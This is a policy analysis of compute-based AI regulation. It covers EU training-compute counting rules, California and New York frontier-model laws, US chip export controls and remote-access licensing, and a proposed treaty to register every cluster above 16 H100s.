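The rules are less clear when the teacher and student models belong to one company. The guidelines treat a developer's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle, and they list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where a model begins and ends. On that reading, the student might have the same duties as the teacher. But the counting rules exclude the teacher's training even if teacher and student are the same model. The Commission may have to decide case by case.

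In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned considers a company that never offers its teacher model in the EU and sells only the student model distilled from it there. He notes that this strategy might fail because the AI Act also allows the EU to classify models by their capabilities.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest regulating every student model whose teacher model is above the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for models made this way. The first option seems better for distillation. A student rarely becomes much more capable than its teacher, and a tenfold reduction would add many students whose teachers are unremarkable.

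Model expansion means adding new, untrained parameters to a finished model and training the enlarged version. The studies that Pistillo and Villalobos reviewed found that this takes 20% to 76% less computation than training a model of the same size from scratch. The EU counts the computation behind the inherited weights, so a developer cannot reset the total to zero by expanding a model. But expansion can still lower the total. If it halves the necessary computation, a developer can reach with 6 × 10^24 operations a capability that would otherwise take 1.2 × 10^25.

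Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the EU threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP for expanded models, or even to 2 × 10^24. But every efficiency improvement has a similar effect, and a separate threshold for each method would soon become unmanageable. Erben and colleagues warn that new techniques can appear in less than a year, and they prefer general principles to a long list of specific rules.

Erben and colleagues propose a more lenient rule for combined models than the Commission's. If a developer built one model from ten others that each took 10^25 FLOP to train, their rule would count only the largest, for a total of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines appear to require the sum, 10^26. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their rule could let a developer hide some computation, but they had seen no sign that this was common.

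Inference compute is the widest gap because it needs no extra training. A trained model can often give better answers by using more compute on each request, for example by making many attempts and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 10^26. In mathematics and programming, inference can replace even more training compute, though each answer costs much more.

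Combining finished models can also help. In an experiment Harned describes, six openly available models working together beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on an automated test.

The EU guidelines count inference when it produces private training data, but not when a model answers its users. Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually high inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the total. This would be difficult because the conversion rate depends on the task, and customers may choose how long a model works on their requests. They also expect cost to limit such heavy use of inference, since the developer pays for the extra compute every time someone uses the model.

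Regulators could instead monitor models in use. *Beyond Training* rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. They work best when the company running the model cooperates, and none would be adequate against a highly capable state.

### Checking a declared total

The Commission needs a way to check the training compute estimates that companies submit. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing two calculations, one based on the model's size and data and the other on the chips and hours used. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but according to its records it ran 10,000 H100s for 60 days. At 40% utilisation, those chips would have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations, and the developer would have to explain the difference.

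The comparison can detect only large errors. Erben and colleagues examined 23 models and found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommended that developers report both figures and use their geometric mean, but the Commission lets developers choose either method.

Regulators could also check cloud companies' records, but Erben and colleagues say it is unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators the legal authority to demand them. Another check would be to look for models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute, though it would be hard to tell whether a developer had underreported its compute or used it efficiently.

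Finding an undeclared model is harder still. The options include protecting whistleblowers, requiring cloud companies to check who their largest customers are, and keeping a database of large clusters. The EU's register of data centres could help with the database, but it doesn't record which chips a site contains. Erben and colleagues doubt that regulators can check everything without new laws or international agreements.

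### The first months of enforcement

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The maximum fine for a developer is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

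The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. Its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models, but the Commission has not named them. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

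In October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It linked that number to safety and security measures, but Mondaq's account does not match this. Arab48 also noted that a request is not a finding that a company has broken the law.

As Mondaq describes them, neither set of requests covered whether companies had calculated their training compute correctly. They therefore provide little evidence about how many developers have stayed below the threshold or how honestly the others have reported.

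The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. There is also a public list of companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48. This list cannot replace a list of models, because a developer may sign without having a model above 10^25 FLOP, or have such a model and not sign.

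### The state laws and their revenue test

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of "frontier models", defined as models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes compute used for fine-tuning and other substantial changes, but the definition does not mention compute used to generate synthetic data. A developer whose total passes 10^26 only when that compute is counted could argue that the law does not apply.

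SB 53 requires all the developers it covers to report serious safety incidents to the state and to publish certain information when they release a frontier model. Developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally.

New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with lawmakers to replace the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. The amended law applies from 2027 and will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days.

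Both states count the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. If a laboratory earns $100 million and its parent company earns $450 million from other businesses, their combined revenue is $550 million and the laboratory must meet the full duties. This rule prevents a large company from avoiding those duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. Neither state counts the revenue of an investor or cloud provider that supplies most of a developer's money or chips but does not control it.

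State laws also address modified and distilled models. Under SB 53, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a frontier developer only if its own training uses, or will use, more than 10^26 operations, so the law covers almost no one who adapts an existing model. A model distilled from another, called a student, likewise falls under the law only if enough computation went into the student itself. New York's original bill went further and covered a student of a frontier model if the computation for distilling it cost more than $5 million. Such a rule addresses the gap in the EU guidelines, but regulators would have to know which model the developer distilled from.

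SB 53 does not require an outside audit. A large developer must describe in its plan how it uses third parties to assess risks, and it may not make materially false statements about its compliance. To check compliance, the state depends mostly on the company's own account, what outsiders can learn from the published documents, and whistleblowers, whom the law protects.

The revenue test mainly protects start-ups from paperwork. It adds nothing to what a regulator knows about a model, and two companies that train identical models could have different duties. It also lags behind growth, since a company that earns $50 million one year and $5 billion the next does not count as large until the third year.

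California's revenue test could miss a well-funded company with little or no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded in June 2024, raised $1 billion within three months without a product. That would pay for several 10^26 training runs, on Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate of $70 million in computing costs for each. A company in this position would have only the lighter duties in California, however capable its model was.

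A publicly funded government laboratory might have no revenue either. California could do little to enforce its rules against a foreign state's laboratory, whatever its revenue. The EU's test has no revenue condition, but a laboratory that never offers its model on the European market could also fall outside it.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate developers by their spending would avoid some of these problems. A company that spends $1 billion a year on advanced AI research would be listed even if it had no sales. The regulator would look at how the company manages risk across all its work, including models it never releases.

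A threshold based on research spending would make several of the counting questions less important. Money spent on a teacher model, synthetic data or a failed experiment is all research spending, so nobody would have to decide which model it belongs to. Regulators would still need a rule for combining affiliates' spending, and companies could dispute which costs count as AI research. A more serious problem is that a small firm could distill a powerful teacher and stay far below $1 billion. The developer's research budget would also exclude any extra inference compute that customers gave a finished model.

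*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is sceptical of thresholds based on a developer's general characteristics, such as its size. A small company can build a very capable model, while a large company in another industry may use AI in ways that create little extra risk. This objection is strong against a list based on revenue or staff numbers alone, but weaker against Ball and Ramakrishnan's version, since a supermarket chain is unlikely to spend $1 billion on advanced AI research.

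SB 53 resolves half of the objection because its full duties apply only to developers that reach both 10^26 training operations and $500 million in revenue. The supermarket chain stays off the list unless it trains a frontier model. The small company with a very capable model still has lighter duties, or none under the law's frontier-model rules if it used less than 10^26 operations to train the model.

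## US export limits on chips and rented computing

US export controls apply when someone sells AI chips, while laws based on training compute apply later, to developers that already have the chips to train a large model. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required exporters to get a licence before sending the most powerful AI chips to China. BIS has changed its thresholds several times, largely because Nvidia and its Chinese customers found lawful ways to stay below them.

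The controls rate each chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip performs twice as many operations but each counts for half as much. If a chip's formats give different results, the highest one counts. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group. The 2023 reporting order did not weight operations by the size of the numbers, so its cluster threshold could mean anywhere from 25,000 to 101,000 chips.

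### Chips redesigned to fit

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence for chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, in today's terms, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS included the data-rate condition because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share their results, so slow connections hold up the whole cluster.

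Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and a connection speed of exactly 600. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a chip that needed no licence, the A800, which had the same computing rate but a connection speed of 400. In 2023 it added another, the H800, which was an H100 with its connection speed cut from 900 to 400.

Chinese developers still trained good models despite the slower connections. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained V3, then one of the best openly available models, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers had put a lot of work into software that made better use of the connections. The 2022 rule made training harder, but it let Chinese companies buy nearly all the computing power it was meant to deny them.

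BIS closed this gap a year later with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped connection speed and kept the performance threshold, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains. It also added a measure called performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. Exporters now needed a licence for a chip with either:

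- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more

The density test makes it harder to avoid the limits by buying a larger number of small chips that together match the restricted ones. If a designer divided an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is below 4,800. But each would also have a quarter of the silicon, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would need a licence. If the designer divided the H100 into ten, each chip would have a TPP of 1,583 and fall outside both tests, but the buyer would need ten times as many chips, with extra boards and connections, to get the same computing rate.

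A designer could also lower the density by spreading the same circuits over more silicon. This makes the chip more expensive, and its TPP still has to stay below 4,800.

BIS created an intermediate category for chips a little below these thresholds. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls this category a "gray zone". Exporters had to notify the government before selling such a chip to China, so that BIS could object. One part of the category started at a TPP of 2,400, and another at a density of 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell below both, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9.

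| Chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB/s) | Density | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia cut the H20's performance much more than the A800's. Its computing rate was only about 15% of the H100's, which made it a poor chip for training. But it kept the H100's connection speed and could read from its memory slightly faster than the H100, and memory speed often matters more than arithmetic for running a finished model (inference). The 2023 rule measured only arithmetic, so it missed a chip that was good at inference. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 because of the chip's memory speed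 and its connection speed, a measure that BIS had dropped eighteen months earlier.

US policy on selling chips to China has since loosened somewhat. In January 2026, BIS changed how it reviews some applications with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS still presumes it will refuse most sales to China, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a limited route for considering lower-performance chips case by case.

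### 26.9 million TPP a year

A per-chip threshold does not limit how many chips a buyer can accumulate. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and small orders.

The small-order exception let a customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, in any number of shipments, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That limit is equivalent to 1,699 H100s.

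The allowance limited how many chips a customer could receive in a calendar year, but not how many it could accumulate. A customer could have received 1,699 H100s in December and another 1,699 in January. After three years it could have had about 5,100, enough to train a model using more than 10^25 operations in under two months. The allowance also applied to each recipient separately, so a buyer with several companies might have claimed it several times.

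The allowance was never tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS formally withdrew the rule in November 2026.

### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies could also use chips in someone else's data centre over the internet. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power as a service was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert by the law firm Wiley Rein. The provider does not send the customer any hardware, software or technology. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

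Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to an analysis in the National Law Review (2026). The analysis links the imports to new data centres that served Chinese customers and to the suspected illegal re-export of some chips to China. Import figures alone cannot distinguish chips used in those data centres from chips sent on to China.

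The October 2023 rule might have prevented some of this. It required a licence for exports to any country if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that this requirement applies to such companies worldwide, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could not buy the chips without a licence. But the 2023 rule did not specify whether chips owned by a Malaysian company and used by a Chinese tenant were "for" the tenant, and most of the industry assumed that they were not.

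### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, addresses renting directly. It requires a licence for anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on abroad, if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or one of more than 20 other countries under US arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran.

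The National Law Review calculates how much hardware it takes to exceed 12 million TPP:

| Chip | TPP | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The threshold applies to the computing power these companies can use, not to the size of the data centre. A site in Norway with 100,000 chips needs no licence under this rule if it serves only European customers. If the operator later gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips, and the operator must get a licence even if it had no part in importing them. A supplier that ships chips without a licence must warn the recipient about this requirement, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

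The chips in a cluster of 758 H100s need about half a megawatt, or perhaps one megawatt with servers and cooling. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The new threshold is less than half the annual allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule. It counts the computing power available at one time, so a customer cannot stay under it by building a larger cluster over several years.

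BIS also said that the 2023 wording already covered renting. In its view, chips are "for" a Chinese company if that company buys them or uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. A data centre can therefore need a licence because of either the amount of computing power it provides to Chinese companies or their share of its total. The table applies both tests to invented data centres outside the US.

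| H100s at the site | Rented to one Chinese company | TPP provided | Above 12 million? | More than half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 600 | 9.5 million | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 400 | 6.3 million | No | No |
| Two linked sites with 1,000 each | 400 at each | 12.7 million | Yes | No |

The share test catches small data centres that mainly serve one Chinese customer. Only the third data centre, which provides the least computing power to the Chinese company, needs no licence.

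### Linked data centres

The last row of the table depends on an aggregation rule. BIS adds together data centres that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them "as a unified whole". The connection may be digital or physical, so the sites need not be close together or linked by a dedicated cable.

BIS now looks at how the operator uses a connection instead of setting a minimum speed. The 2024 reporting proposal had set a minimum of 300 Gbit/s, which risked treating a cloud company's entire network as one cluster because of a single fast cable. The new approach resembles the EPA's test for chemical tanks, which depends on whether one accident could reach both tanks. Both tests are weak in that the owner makes the first judgement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators of several sites to consider whether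 BIS would count the sites together, and whether to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

The aggregation rule does not clearly cover a customer that rents from several unconnected providers. If a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of three unrelated data centres, it has 2,100 H100s, but each provider's share is below the threshold. The company would have trouble using them all for one training run unless its software could tolerate slow connections between sites, as newer distributed training methods are meant to. It could easily use them to run finished models for its own customers, since each site can answer different requests.

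It is also unclear whether chips rented to different customers are counted together. Suppose a data centre rents 400 H100s each to two unrelated Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes BIS as counting the access that covered companies receive, which suggests a total of 800, enough to require a licence. Katten advises operators to track the amount for each customer group, which suggests two separate totals of 400. BIS's explanation refers to "an entity" in one place and to "companies" in another. Counting all such customers together would be safer for an operator, and would stop one customer from evading the threshold by posing as two.

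### Ownership and control

Tracing ownership to the ultimate parent company prevents a Chinese developer from renting through a foreign subsidiary. If a Beijing company owns a Cayman Islands company that owns a Singapore company, any computing power the Singapore company rents counts as rented by a Chinese company. California and New York combine affiliates' revenue for a similar reason.

BIS expects suppliers to obtain the parent's name and also the data centre's checks on whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS says this is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes this as broadening the idea of an ultimate parent to include control as well as ownership.

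A start-up that moves its headquarters from China to Singapore could be a difficult case if it has no parent company and its Chinese founder keeps 30% of the shares. The checks should reveal the founder's stake, but the start-up may not meet the legal definition, since its headquarters are no longer in China. An exporter would have to decide whether to ask for a licence, and BIS has published no percentage to guide that decision.

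BIS also considers what customers do with the computing power. If a Japanese company rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, BIS treats the rental as serving the Chinese company. This should make intermediaries less useful for evading the limits, but a data centre often cannot tell what its customers are training, let alone for whom. It can ask them and put a promise in the contract.

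### When a data centre does not answer

Exporters need a licence only if they have "knowledge" of the prohibited use, which would normally encourage them not to ask. But US export law already counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. Under the new rule, BIS also presumes knowledge if a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

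Under CFATS, officials could similarly presume that a chemical facility was high-risk if it failed to declare, but only if they knew it existed. BIS has an advantage because data centres have to buy chips from a small number of suppliers, and those suppliers risk penalties if they ship to a customer that does not answer.

False answers to a questionnaire are harder to deal with than missing ones. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and US policy, argues that computing capacity already reaches Chinese firms through companies that appear unconnected to them. It points to Megaspeed, which has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed that Megaspeed is under criminal investigation, though this does not prove that it broke the law. If a buyer of that size could hide its real customers, a questionnaire would probably not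 have revealed them.

### What fits under 12 million TPP

A customer that stays just below the threshold still gets a useful amount of computing power. Using the round figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for an H100, 757 of them running for a year at 40% utilisation would perform:

757 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

This is just under the 10^25 at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and the developer would cross that threshold about 17 days later. The two thresholds are therefore close for a customer that trains one model for a year, though nothing in the BIS rule suggests that BIS chose 12 million for this reason.

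The US and EU thresholds are less close if the developer trains with lower-precision numbers. The US measure, TPP, gives an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one, but the EU counts them equally.

| Format | Operations per second at 12 million TPP | Operations in a year at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.5 × 10^17 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit | 1.5 × 10^18 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 4-bit | 3 × 10^18 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

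The last row requires chips newer than the H100, and utilisation tends to be lower with low-precision numbers, so these are upper estimates. Even so, a company could train a model well above the EU threshold without renting enough computing power for its provider to need a licence.

DeepSeek reported, for example, that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours. The 2,048 H800s it used had a total TPP of 32 million, well above the threshold, but 757 H100s could have done the same work in about five months.

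By late 2026, a model like V3 was far behind the best ones. A company limited to 757 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations with 16-bit numbers. The threshold therefore prevents a customer from training a leading model on chips rented from any one provider, but the customer could still train a competent model or improve one that somebody else has published.

### American sites and recommender systems

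The rule covers exports, so a data centre in the United States can rent any number of chips to a Chinese company without a licence under this rule. The National Law Review and ChinaTalk both point this out, and ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify it.

The US government is stopping Chinese companies from renting American chips everywhere except in the United States. This gap looks odd, though US courts and investigators could get records much more easily from a site in Virginia than from one in Johor, in southern Malaysia. But the government would first have to know there was something to investigate. The 2023 reporting order could have led to reports on foreign customers' large training runs, but it is no longer in force.

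BIS also made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose what products or videos to show each user. The data centre must provide the computing power only for such systems, and the supplier must report the customer, the amount of TPP and the checks it made. Systems that generate text, images, software or other new content do not qualify.

The definition is narrow, but a customer could switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model. BIS could not detect the switch from electricity use, so it would need records of the computing work, or an inspector, to check that the customer was keeping to the exception.

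ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites used by Chinese tenants, gets 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes this customer to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance may well genuinely use a large part of its computing for recommendation. If BIS accepted a general statement saying so, the exception could cover a good share of the computing power the rule was meant to restrict.

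Katten also found a contradiction in the text. The rule excludes recommender systems from the licence requirement, but BIS says in its explanation that operators serving them need a licence after 90 days. Katten recommends that companies check with BIS before relying on the exclusion.

### Five countries, and perhaps a sixth

BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because it considers the risk too high that chips sold there will end up in China. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence if the exporter reports the shipments every month. The government can add more countries, for example if smugglers move elsewhere.

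Law firms disagree about whether the rule also imposes a new licence requirement on chips for the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight says it does, except in transactions between approved companies. WilmerHale, Katten, Jones Day and Morrison Foerster list only the five countries, as does BIS's own summary.

The most likely explanation is that an older requirement is still in force. In 2023, BIS began requiring a licence for a group of countries that included the UAE, and Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule restores the earlier requirements for that group. In July 2026, the Commerce Department eased controls on the UAE, which opened the way for its government to get AI chips without a licence, according to *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026). Holland & Knight may be describing what remains of the 2023 requirement after that change.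 If so, chips for the UAE can still need a licence, but the UAE is not among the five countries that BIS singled out in November.

### How much computing China rents

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026, and about a third (the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s) of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models. The second share is higher because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than the chips China makes itself.

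ChinaTalk calls these figures illustrative. In April it estimated that more than a third of all China's computing power was rented. The lower figure comes from a new model, so it does not mean that Chinese companies are renting less. Its count of computing power at sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam grew by about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. ChinaTalk had to infer who the tenants at these sites were.

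About 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three data centres in Johor, all far too big to fall below a threshold of 758 H100s. To keep 1.2 million H100s below it, Chinese companies would have to spread them over nearly 1,600 unconnected data centres. This would be so expensive that companies that want to keep their computing power are more likely to use the recommender exception, hide their ownership or rent in the United States.

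ChinaTalk also modelled how far the rule might set China back. By the end of 2028, every 10 percentage points of the rented computing power that the rule stops would put China's supply of computing power for advanced models a little over a month behind where it would otherwise be. Stopping half of the rented computing power would put the supply five or six months behind. The capabilities of Chinese models would probably be delayed less, because Chinese developers can also learn from other companies' models.

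The result depends mostly on how many licences BIS grants and how much computing power leaks through intermediaries, and neither is known. BIS has said only that it will judge applications case by case, and it expects about a hundred more a year. Its earlier decisions suggest it may be strict. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. These chips would have roughly doubled China's supply of rented computing power.

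### Authority and enforcement

BIS may not have the legal power to impose all of this. It had long held that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have let it restrict such services. Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether existing law gives BIS enough authority, since the rule appears to regulate a service that one foreign company provides to another. BIS can argue that it is regulating the use of American chips, and that it has always claimed authority over them after they leave the country.

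The rule's political support is also uncertain. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue it. The Commerce Department still has to enforce the rule. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will, partly because President Trump intervened on behalf of Nvidia's chief executive a week after the rule came out.

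Data centres that were already providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they face "future export restrictions". This could be a serious penalty for a company that needs each new generation of chips, but a much milder one for a company that plans to run its existing chips until they wear out. WilmerHale notes that BIS has not specified which prohibition such a licence would lift.

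BIS has also made applying for a licence risky. If the 2023 rule always covered renting, a data centre operator that asks for a licence to keep serving its main Chinese customer may be admitting to three years of violations. BIS encourages such companies to report themselves, and Katten advises them to speak to a lawyer first. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's account of the earlier law contestable. An operator that doubts BIS will enforce the rule could reasonably decide to say nothing, and BIS would lose the declarations it needs to find out who is renting which computing resources.

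BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule. In late November, BIS announced no amendment on its home page (*Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*), but warned there that the instructions for claiming an exclusion might change.

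## The proposal to register every cluster above 16 chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which states would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. By comparison, the US rule on rented computing starts to apply at 758 H100s. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with today's methods. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

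The United States and China would lead the agreement, and either could veto its decisions. The rules for training a new model would depend on its training compute:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical AI |

In the middle band, a developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China would have to approve the training run in writing.

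The ban would start at 10^24 FLOP of training compute, a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It would cover a model like DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, but nobody could add more than 10^23 FLOP of training to them.

Each state would have 120 days to bring its clusters into declared sites and submit a register of them. The register would list the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and the state would update it every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Moving any chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips would still count until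 inspectors certified their destruction.

### Why the line is at 16

Anyone with a few chips and enough patience could in theory reach 10^24 FLOP. The site threshold therefore has to be low enough to make the wait impractical. Scher and colleagues assume that the owner trains with 8-bit numbers, at which an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, and achieves 50% utilisation:

16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s

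At that rate, 16 chips take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The owner of an unregistered cluster could fairly easily do some training that the treaty requires developers to report, but a banned run would take so long that better methods might overtake it.

With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, as in the earlier tables, the time rises from two years to five. The next table compares the proposal with other thresholds under the same assumptions.

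| Threshold | Largest cluster below it, in H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 US reporting order | about 101,000 | about 7 hours |
| 2026 US rule on rented chips | 757 | about 38 days |
| EU data-centre register (500 kW) | about 710 | about 41 days |
| Proposed treaty | 16 | about 5 years |

Scher and colleagues did not set the threshold below 16 chips, partly because small clusters are hard to find. They think intelligence services could easily locate sites with 100,000 chips, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly 2% of the minimum for the EU's register, so neither an electricity threshold nor a satellite image would reveal them.

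The 16-chip threshold may also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold each year. At that rate, the threshold would have to drop to about five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three to give the same protection. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, and the threshold could stay at 16 chips only if those restrictions worked.

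### Who would have to register

The treaty would count chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines carry more than 25 Gbit/s in total, or if their owners network them to do a job together. The table applies these conditions to invented owners.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | On the register? |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher with one server of eight H100s | 8 | No |
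| A laboratory with two such servers | 16 | No, because only clusters above 16 count |
| Three laboratories in one building, with one such server each | 24 | Yes, even if the servers are not connected |
| A start-up with one server of eight B200s | about 18 | Yes |
| Two offices with 10 H100s each, training one model together | 20 | Yes, whatever the speed of the connection |

Scher and colleagues want to exempt hobbyists from registration, and very few individuals own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. But because the limit is set in computing power, fewer chips are needed to reach it with each new generation, and a single server can already exceed it.

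Many universities would also have to register. Hyperdimensional notes that most have at best a few hundred AI chips, which all their staff share. A cluster of 200 chips is tiny by commercial standards but more than ten times the proposed threshold.

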